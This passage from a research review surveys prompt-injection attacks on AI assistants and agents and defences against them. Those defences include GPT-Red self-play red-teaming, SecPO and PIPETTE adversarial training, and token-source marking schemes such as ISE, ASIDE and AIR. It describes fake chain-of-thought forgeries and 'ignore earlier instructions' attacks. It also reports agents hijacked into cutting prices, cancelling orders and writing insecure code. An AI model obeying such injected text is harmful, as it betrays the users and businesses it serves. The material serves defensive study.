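Both prompt injection tests in the table are static. To test the models against adaptive attacks, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and offered bounties for successful attacks. The bounty for each pairing of a model with a task type was usually $510, shared among the successful attackers. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, averaging 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the trained model, averaging 52. The group also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model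 against a frozen copy of the defended model. The attacking model's success rate started low and kept climbing. A defended model that stops learning is a fixed target for attackers, and Guo and colleagues suggested training the two models together.

### Training the attacker too

OpenAI did this on a large scale with GPT-Red, an attacking model it announced in July 2026. It learns through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. Wallace and colleagues describe each round roughly as follows:

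1. Choose a defender and a task for it, such as answering a question from the user's mail.
2. Choose where hostile text could enter and what the attacker should achieve, such as leaking a password.
3. Let GPT-Red draft an attack, try it on the defender and revise it.
4. Check that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
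6. Reward both models and update them by reinforcement learning.

GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it cannot do well by abandoning the task whenever something looks suspicious.

The threat model lets GPT-Red change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the tools themselves. It can usually read the user's latest message and the content it will alter. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and can sometimes read everything the defender did in response, including the probability of each token. This is like a stranger who knows what the mailbox owner has just asked and can test attacks on a copy of the assistant. Few real attackers know that much. However, a real attacker could send several coordinated emails, which the single insertion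 point rules out.

When OpenAI trained an attacker against one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one. In an experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. Early in training, it produced simple orders to ignore earlier instructions. It later produced "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same type of attack, which fits their finding that models identify the source of text largely by its style.

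A smaller experiment on IH-Challenge tasks gives the clearest evidence that training the attacker helps. OpenAI compared defenders trained against a self-play attacker with defenders trained against frozen attackers, including some that could test and refine their attacks. Defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and were the most robust at the end.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from a public indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans with a single untested attack and did much better once it could try attacks on the target, so part of GPT-Red's strength comes from being able to test its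 attacks first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The competition had also fixed the scenarios in advance.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

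OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks, with results that varied widely by test. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to OpenAI, and GPT-Red's success rate in the recreated competition fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. For the hardest tests, OpenAI had reserved the strongest attacks, entire datasets and all of agentic coding, keeping them out of training. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

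OpenAI reports that general capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot use its abilities. The comparisons between production models do not isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI had already trained several of them on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

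### A better model to imitate

SecPO, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, combines adversarial training with a change to the DPO loss. Under certain assumptions, minimising that loss is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward}\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})\big)$$

Here *x*<sub>inj</sub> is an input with an injection, and π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>ref</sub> are again the model in training and the undefended original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty normally protects utility by keeping the model in training close to the original. But the original tends to follow injections, so on injected inputs the penalty pulls the model in training towards the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

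Chen and colleagues therefore ask what an ideal model would do. It would respond to an injected input exactly as it responds to *x*<sub>clean</sub>, the same input without the injection. On clean input, it would respond exactly as the undefended model does, so it would lose no utility:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

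Nobody has such a model, but its answers are available during training. The developer added the injection, so the developer also has the clean input and can give it to the undefended model. Replacing the insecure reference with the ideal one gives the SecPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m), \quad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]$$

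As before, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the good answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the answer to the injection; *m* is the margin. DPO's margin is the same except that it also has *x*<sub>inj</sub> in the denominators.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the undefended model gives the two answers these log-probabilities:

| Input | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | −60 | −20 |
| Clean | −20 | −80 |

The injection has turned a lead of 60 for the good answer into a lead of 40 for the bad one. Let *g* and *b* be the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the good and bad answers on the injected input. Then

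$$m_{\text{DPO}} = 0.1\,[(g + 60) - (b + 20)] = 0.1\,(g - b + 40)$$

$$m_{\text{SecPO}} = 0.1\,[(g + 20) - (b + 80)] = 0.1\,(g - b - 60)$$

SecPO's margin is always 10 below DPO's. For a single example, both losses push the weights in the same direction, with a strength proportional to the gradient weight σ(−*m*), where *m* is the margin. When the good answer leads by 10, DPO's margin is 5 and its gradient weight is 0.007, so the example barely affects training under DPO. SecPO's margin is −5 and its gradient weight is 0.993. SecPO's gradient weight falls to one half only when the lead reaches 60, which was the undefended model's lead on clean input.

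SecPO puts more weight than DPO on the examples where the injection changed the undefended model's preference most. Where the injection barely changed that preference, the two losses weight the example nearly the same. In a comparison without adversarial training, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad answer to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

The formal link between the SecPO loss and the ideal model assumes that the preference labels follow a particular statistical model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown this for their fixed good and bad answers. The case for SecPO therefore depends mainly on how the trained models perform.

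### SecPO's training attacks and results

For each training example, SecPO searches for an injection that works against the latest version of the model. Eight searches start from different templates, such as false claims of authority or urgency. In each round, one language model rewrites the candidates, the model in training responds, and another language model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection. After 30 rounds (240 tries in total), the highest-scoring injection goes into the training example. With many searches running at the same time, training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

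Chen and colleagues saved the resulting injections and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B, with no new search. They tested both models with attack methods that training had not used. The table shows the success rates on SEP as they added each part of the method to Meta SecAlign:

| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | With adversarial training | With the SecPO loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
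| Llama, genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, genetic search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both parts helped in every test. The new loss mattered especially for Qwen under genetic search, perhaps because the saved injections had targeted a different model. Average utility across six tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics was 47.5% for Llama, up from 46.9% before any defensive training, and 89.1% for Qwen, up from 88.9%.

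The training examples were single questions with some data, yet the protection carried over to agents. In AgentDojo, no static attack succeeded against the SecPO-trained Qwen, and genetic search succeeded in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%). These tests again repeated the user's request in the context. On DTaP, a set of 1,838 more varied agent tasks with strong fixed injections, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for Meta SecAlign and 50.8% for the undefended model.

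Some DTaP injections closely resemble the user's own task. In one, the user asks for a diagnosis and the injection asks for a plausible but wrong one. The SecPO model gave the right diagnosis and the Meta SecAlign model gave a wrong one. Across 481 such cases, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

The SecPO model could also still act on ordinary data. In one task from AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, the user asked it to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and buy another pair if the rating was below 4.0. The model found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the budget. It completed 71.7% of AgentDyn tasks, the same as the undefended model.

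Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that writes instructions on a picture and refines them over as many as 1,600 attempts. It succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 77% to 100% of cases. Surprisingly, it never succeeded against the SecPO model for any of three goals, although training had included only text. Accuracy on harmless document images fell from 96.0% to 95.2%.

The attacks that still work resemble social engineering. Chen and colleagues examined 147 successful attacks on agents and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the model to repair a programming environment, and a project file contained a claim that the tests also required some unrelated, insecure code. The model made the repair and wrote the insecure code. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also completed the user's task, so the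 user might not have noticed anything wrong.

### Scoring a reasoning model token by token

Chen and colleagues trained and tested SecPO with Qwen's reasoning switched off. An injection can also influence the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that covers both reasoning and answers. Like SecPO, it trains the model to respond to injected input as the undefended model responds to clean input, but it gives feedback on each token instead of comparing whole answers.

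A model often answers both the user's request and the injected one. Peng and colleagues show a case where the user asks about biodiversity and the injection asks for an extra sentence about winter. Meta SecAlign explains biodiversity well and then adds the sentence. A single score for the whole response does not identify which words were wrong.

In SecOPD, the model in training reads the injected input and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean input and scores each token of that response. The feedback on token *z<sub>t</sub>* is

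$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t})$$

where *z*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the response so far. Suppose the model in training gives "winter" a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.001. The feedback is about −6.2, which strongly discourages the word. If both give "species" a probability of 0.3, the feedback is zero and training leaves that word alone.

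SecOPD's original training used only simple simulated injections, as did Meta SecAlign's. But PISmith succeeded against the resulting Qwen3.6-27B in 9.0% of cases, compared with 94.0% for Meta SecAlign and 61.2% for reinforcement learning with one score per response. The SecOPD model's average utility across seven benchmarks was 88.1%, the same as the undefended model's. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often against the model trained with one score per response (0.7%, compared with 4.7% for SecOPD), but that model also completed fewer tasks (82.5%, compared with 90.7%).

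Results against one adaptive attack did not reliably predict results against others. When Chen and colleagues retested SecOPD, genetic search succeeded in 86.7% of cases. They then repeated SecOPD's training with the stronger injections from SecPO's search, changing nothing else, and genetic search succeeded in 34.4% of cases and PISmith in 0.4%. Better feedback had therefore not made up for the weak attacks in the original training. The SEP tests ran with reasoning off. With reasoning on, DTaP's attack success rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

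SecOPD trains the model to reason as though the injection were absent, so the model's reasoning does not mention the attack. Peng and colleagues note that this could hamper an external detector that looks for signs of an attack in that reasoning.

### When more attacks make a weaker defence

The effect of training depends on more than the strength of each attack. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on more attack data came out easier to hijack, a finding Zorz (2026) reported in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. *PIPETTE* compared two attackers that learn through reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Of 560 practice tasks, PISmith broke Qwen3-4B at least once in 68.75% and supplied 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

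He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by fine-tuning on correct responses. They tested the results on 40 AgentDojo cases with three unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, and includes a third collection from PIPETTE, the group's own method:

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
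|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But there were only 40 cases, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points. The gap was 19 cases to 11 in the first row and only one or two cases in the others. As Zorz points out, simple attacks had also already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen model in all 40 cases. The study shows that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence. It is only weak evidence that extra attacks usually do harm, and PIPETTE's collection for Qwen was the largest of all, at 8,299.

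He and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of variety in the attacks. An attacker rewarded for every success may keep repeating a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer can therefore score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The defended model may then train on thousands of versions of the same few tricks and learn nothing about other tricks.

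To measure how varied the attack methods were, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful injection redirects the agent. They reduced these explanations to a small dictionary of recurring strategies. Another language model then scored how completely the dictionary accounted for a new attack, on a scale *E* from 0 to 1. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on unfamiliar attacks, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early rounds. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

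PIPETTE builds this measure into the attacker's reward. Besides the usual reward for success, the attacker receives

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that the dictionary mostly explains, with *E* = 0.9, earns an extra 0.1. One that relies on something new, with *E* = 0.2, earns an extra 0.8. The dictionary grows as training continues, so a new trick soon stops paying.

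These results support the group's explanation but don't settle it, because the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled their attempts, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement. The explanation also fits OpenAI's experience with a single defender, where the attacker became repetitive too. OpenAI responded by using more varied opponents, while PIPETTE rewards variety in methods.

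PIPETTE also changes how the defending agent learns. The agent checks in its reasoning whether the latest data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. PIPETTE gives feedback on each token by comparing how likely the token is when the model is told to ignore the injection with how likely it is when the model is told to follow it. Qwen3-4B trained this way completed 65.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, up from 61.9% before training. Plain fine-tuning on the same attacks lowered the figure to 58.8%.

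On the 40 test cases, genetic search succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B 5% of the time with PIPETTE, 30% with SecOPD and 70% with no defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 2.5% with PIPETTE, 12.5% with Meta SecAlign and 17.5% with no defence. Meta SecAlign looks far safer here than in Chen and colleagues' SEP tests, where genetic search succeeded against it 89.1% of the time. The attacker in PIPETTE's tests was a small model with about 250 tries instead of 800, and it had to make an agent complete an entire task. The low success rate against Llama with no defence suggests that much of the apparent safety came from how hard the test was for the attacker.

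PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the undefended model before the defender's training begins. This takes less compute than self-play, but He and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after the model has been hardened.

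## Can the boundary between instructions and data be built into the architecture?

The defences described so far train a model to respect a boundary marked only by a few special tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this signal is likely to weaken in a long context, for example when a model summarises a novel.

Architectural defences label every token with its source. The surrounding software passes the labels to the model in a second list alongside the tokens. The model turns each label into numbers and combines them with the numbers that represent the token. An attacker can choose the words but not the labels, so no wording can turn a data token into an instruction token. The model still has to learn to treat the two kinds of token differently.

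### Adding a source vector

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, adds a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

Here *x<sub>m</sub>* is the token at position *m*, *h<sub>m</sub>* is its source (system, user, data or the model's own output), *E*<sup>tok</sup> is the model's usual table of embeddings, and *E*<sup>seg</sup> has one vector per source. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and "forward" had the embedding (3, 1). If the user vector were (0.2, 0.4) and the data vector (0.5, −0.5), "forward" would enter the model as (3.2, 1.4) in the owner's request and as (3.5, 0.5) in a stranger's email.

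Fine-tuning adjusts these vectors along with the model's weights. The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that used similar vectors to mark which of two passages a token belonged to. With four sources and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the vectors add only 16,384 parameters to a model with billions.

Wu and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B with four static attacks from the StruQ study. When the model was fine-tuned on examples without attacks, the four attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on average with ISE and 49.4% with delimiters. The completion attack alone succeeded 59.6% of the time with ISE and 92.8% with delimiters. After training on simulated injections, both designs stopped nearly all the attacks. They differed again when the attacker put hostile text at both ends of the data, a placement the training had not covered. Attacks then succeeded 9.7% of the time on average with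 ISE and 17.1% with delimiters. Utility scores differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

In separate tests on Llama-3-8B, ISE also raised resistance to system prompt extraction by at least 10 points with each of three training sets. All these attacks were static, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE has limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. It splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

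$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1)$$

Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, while data tokens have theirs rotated by 90 degrees. "Forward" therefore stays at (3, 1) in the owner's request and becomes (−1, 3) in the email. Drawn as arrows from the origin, the two have the same length and meet at a right angle, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Turning the second arrow back by 90 degrees recovers (3, 1), so the rotation loses no information about the word. It also adds no trainable parameters, whereas a second learned embedding for every token would double the size of the embedding table and require a great deal of training text with labelled sources.

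In two dimensions, (−1, 3) would be ambiguous, because another word might have that embedding without any rotation. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, which makes such a coincidence unlikely. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy immediately after the rotation. The model can therefore detect that the software labelled a word as data, but the rotation does not indicate whether the text is hostile, who wrote it, or whether the owner has asked the assistant to follow it. The rotation also does not force the model to ignore anything, so that behaviour has to come from fine-tuning.

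The probe test also suggests that ASIDE has an advantage over ISE. A probe on the ISE model also scored 100% at first, but its accuracy fell to about the level of a standard model in later stages of processing. The ASIDE model kept the highest accuracy throughout. The test included examples with instructions in the data field so that the probe could not succeed by recognising command-like words.

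For the main experiments, the group fine-tuned six base models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, again without attacks. The standard models they used for comparison had special delimiters and a prompt explaining which text was data. ASIDE raised the SEP separation score by between 12.3 and 44.1 points over these models. Utility was about the same, except that Mistral 7B lost ground on one of two measures. Averaged over the six models, the ASR for static attacks was:

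| Test | Standard | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, injection at the end | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, injection at both ends | 45.0% | 36.0% |

ASIDE's effect varied widely between models and benchmarks. On the StruQ attacks with the injection at the end, it reduced the ASR from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. Against direct injection, it lowered the ASR by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and by little or nothing on two others. ISE, which the group trained in the same way, was on average hardly better than the standard models, a much weaker result than Wu and colleagues had found.

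One experiment shows that the rotation itself affects behaviour. It gave the injected words in a trained ASIDE model their unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else, and the model then carried out the injection almost twice as often. ASIDE still fails against more than a quarter of simple, fixed attacks, which is not good enough for an email assistant. It is interesting mainly because any improvement came without training the model to recognise attacks, so it could be combined with adversarial training.

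### Repeating the mark in every layer

ISE and ASIDE both mark tokens once, at the input. A language model then processes them in a series of steps called layers, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that the mark loses its force along the way. Their method, AIR, adds it again at each layer:

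$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

The numbers for token *i* as it enters layer *j* are *x<sub>ij</sub>*, and *k<sub>i</sub>* is the token's privilege level. Instructions rank highest, then data, then the model's own response. AIR adds a vector for level *k<sub>i</sub>* to *x<sub>ij</sub>*, taken from a learned table, *S<sub>j</sub>*. Each layer has its own table, so the vectors can suit the kind of numbers that layer works with. AIR also adds a vector after the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tables add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model.

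How well AIR works depends on the size of the mark. It worked poorly on Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations are much larger than those of the Llama models, until Kariyappa and Suh made the starting vectors five times as large.

They trained three base models with delimiters, ISE or AIR, using the same simulated injections each time. One version of the training only rewarded the right answer, as StruQ does. The other used DPO, as SecAlign does. Static attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases with every design, so they revealed almost nothing about the differences. The researchers then used a faster version of GCG, the adaptive attack that uses the model's weights, and its success rates varied widely:

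| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, right answers only | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, right answers only | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right answers only | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR did best in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report an advantage of 1.6 to 9.2 times over the next best design, although in the last row it is only 1.4 times. Utility stayed close to that of a model without defensive training, except for a 4.2% drop for Llama 3.1 8B when it was trained on right answers only.

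This is the best evidence that a stronger mark helps against an attacker who adapts, because the three designs had the same training. But the attack ran for only 50 rounds of optimisation against the models trained on right answers and only 200 against the others. It also only had to make the model print one word while handling a single short request. Kariyappa and Suh name long conversations and agents as the next things to test.

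DRIP, a related design, edits each data token individually instead of applying the same change to all of them. This is meant to make the model less likely to treat a sentence as a command, while preserving the sentence's meaning. DRIP also uses "residual fusion", which carries a representation of the trusted instruction forward so that it continues to influence the answer.

### Training only a few tokens

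All these designs require the developer to retrain the model. A lighter approach freezes the weights and trains only the embeddings of a few new tokens. It changes the model's input rather than its architecture, but it also stores the defence in embedding values that ordinary text cannot produce.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) place five trained tokens before everything else in the context. They train about 20,000 numbers in total, using StruQ's mixture of ordinary and injected examples, with the undefended model's own answers as targets. A company that sells access to a model could publish the tokens alongside it. An application that reads strangers' email would include them, while one that handles only trusted text would leave them out and use the original model unchanged.

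The trained embeddings are very different from those of words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values in an ordinary token's embedding add up to about 34 on average, compared with 4,332 for a DefensiveToken. This should make DefensiveTokens hard to imitate. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) mentions an attack called MetaBreak, which gets around filters for special tokens by using ordinary tokens with similar embeddings, but no ordinary token has an embedding close to a DefensiveToken's. However, an attacker may be able to overcome the tokens' influence without imitating them.

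On static attacks, DefensiveTokens came close to full retraining. In TaskTracker, a set of 31,000 cases, attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Against an attacker using GCG with full knowledge of the tokens' embeddings, the average success rate fell only from 95.2% to 48.8%. Results on InjecAgent, which tests agents, varied by model. The attack success rate fell from 33.0% to 0.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 23.5% to 15.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

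DefensiveTokens also do not mark where any text came from. The same five tokens sit at the front whatever follows, so the model's existing role markers still have to separate the instruction from the data. *LTBD* (Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters), an October 2026 paper by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, therefore moves the trained tokens to the boundaries. Two tokens enclose the trusted instruction and two enclose the outside data. Training adjusts only these four embeddings, to favour the answer the model gives without the injection over the one it gives when the injection is present.

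Zhao and colleagues compared LTBD with StruQ and DefensiveTokens on static attacks from SEP, which succeeded against the undefended models 74–87% of the time. They did not run GCG, so the last two columns below come from the DefensiveTokens study, where GCG succeeded against the undefended models 94–96% of the time. StruQ here means the version that retrains all the weights.

| Model | StruQ, SEP | DefensiveTokens, SEP | LTBD, SEP | StruQ, GCG | DefensiveTokens, GCG |
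|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 46.2% | 73.6% |

Four trained embeddings defend against static attacks nearly as well as retraining billions of weights, and slightly better on two of the models. The GCG columns are a reason to treat this result with caution. DefensiveTokens also looked close to StruQ on SEP, but GCG attacks succeeded against them more often than against StruQ on every model.

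Zhao and colleagues report a test against "adaptive" attacks, of which no more than 0.48% succeeded. The attacker knows how LTBD works and surrounds the injection with forged delimiters in one of five fixed patterns. The training examples included these patterns, so the test shows that LTBD resists forgeries it was trained on, but not how it would perform if the attacker could search for a more effective attack.

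LTBD's lead over StruQ in utility is also much smaller than the raw scores suggest. LTBD has the highest score of any defence on all four models in one of the two utility tests, but the StruQ scores match those in the DefensiveTokens study, where the undefended models scored 2 to 7 points lower than in Zhao and colleagues' own run. It is therefore fairer to compare each defence with the undefended model from the same run. By that measure, LTBD changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.0 points and StruQ by between −5.4 and +1.4.

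To test whether position matters, Zhao and colleagues trained the same four tokens at the front of the context. SEP attacks on Llama 3.1 8B then succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for tokens at the boundaries. But DefensiveTokens also sit at the front, and with them the attacks succeeded only 2.8% of the time on the same model. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from how well each set of tokens was trained rather than their position.

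### Ignoring the attack or ignoring the text

An attack fails whether the model treats the hostile sentence as data or drops it altogether. But dropping a sentence is a serious mistake when an assistant is translating a letter, and letters often contain sentences that sound like instructions.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 test cases that tell these outcomes apart. In one, the task is to list every university in a passage, and someone has inserted a question asking which state Stanford is in. If the answer includes "California", the model has obeyed the insertion. If Stanford appears in the list, the model has processed the question as data, and if Stanford is missing, the model has ignored it. Some outputs fit none of these descriptions, and a model can both obey and process the same text, so the figures for Llama 3.1 8B do not add up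 to 100%:

| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

Every defence made the model ignore more text. DefensiveTokens had the largest effect, though this had not shown in their ordinary utility scores. ASIDE stopped most of the attacks but processed less of the text correctly than the undefended model did. Meta SecAlign, which changes the training rather than the architecture, allowed the fewest successful attacks and processed the most text correctly. These results don't settle which approach is better, because Meta SecAlign trains on attacks while ASIDE's standard recipe does not, and because the attacks were static.

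Training can partly correct a model's tendency to ignore inserted text. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model with DPO, ranking responses that processed the inserted text above those that ignored it, and those that ignored it above those that obeyed it. On document editing, which was not in the training data, the share of insertions the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed fewer than 1%.

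They also work out when dropping a suspicious passage is worthwhile. Let α be the probability that the passage is hostile, *C*<sub>sec</sub> the cost of obeying a hostile one and *C*<sub>fid</sub> the cost of dropping a harmless one. If those are the only two choices, the system should drop the passage when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

If leaving out a legitimate sentence does a translator nine times as much harm as a hijack, the translator should ignore text only when the probability that it is an injection is above 0.9. For an agent that makes payments, the ratio might be reversed, and the threshold would be 0.1. No single threshold suits both, which is an argument for defences that a developer can switch off, such as DefensiveTokens.

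### When style outweighs the label

All these methods rely on the model using a clear label if it has one. The evidence on role confusion, in which a model registers text as coming from whichever source it sounds like, casts doubt on whether models do this. As described earlier, Ye and colleagues found that models registered text written like a user's mostly as user text, even inside a tool output label.

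Their further experiments show that this affects a model's behaviour. They attacked several OpenAI models with forged reasoning, the "fake chain-of-thought" attack that GPT-Red also discovered. It worked 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate dropped to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the target models were apparently not evaluating the argument at all.

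Attackers can also fake cues other than style. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept a hostile command the same and varied what the surrounding text claimed about its source. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when their probes scored the command as least like user text, and 70% when they scored it as most like user text. The probes scored the command before the model began its response.

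A likely reason is that labels and style nearly always agree in ordinary conversations. Text in the user's role reads like a request, and text in the reasoning role reads like reasoning, so a model can learn to rely on either. The style is present in every sentence of a passage, whereas the label appears only once, at the edge. Adding more labels of the same kind may not help. Ye and colleagues found that the later parts of a long system prompt registered less and less as system text, and that inserting extra system markers made no difference.

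Marking every token removes one of the label's disadvantages, because the mark is then as widespread as the style and an attacker cannot fake it. The other disadvantage remains, because a model trained on examples that always pair request-like text with the instruction mark can keep relying on style and learn little from the mark. Ordinary fine-tuning data mostly has this problem. StruQ's simulated injections break the pattern by putting ordinary requests in the text marked as data. In Wu and colleagues' tests with injections at the end of the data, adding such examples reduced the ASR from 33.7% to 0.2% with ISE and from 49.4% to 0.8% with delimiters, so the examples mattered far more than the type of mark. The mark made a large difference of its own only under GCG, in Kariyappa and Suh's comparison.

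ISE and AIR could also help against forged reasoning, because they label the model's own output separately from data. A forgery in a stranger's email would carry the data mark however convincing it sounded, but it is not known whether the model would use that mark. Ye and colleagues did not test ISE, ASIDE or AIR, though they suggest using their probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents the source of text. Good scores against familiar attacks cannot show this. It would be stronger evidence if the model still represented an email as data when it was written exactly like the owner's own request.

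## Can a model's internal activity reveal an injection?

A model can follow an injection even when its activations contain clear signs of one. Ye and colleagues' probe scores, for example, tracked how often an agent later leaked a file. Other researchers have tried to use such signals to warn of injections. To do this, the email assistant's developer would train a probe to monitor the model's activations while it reads email, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

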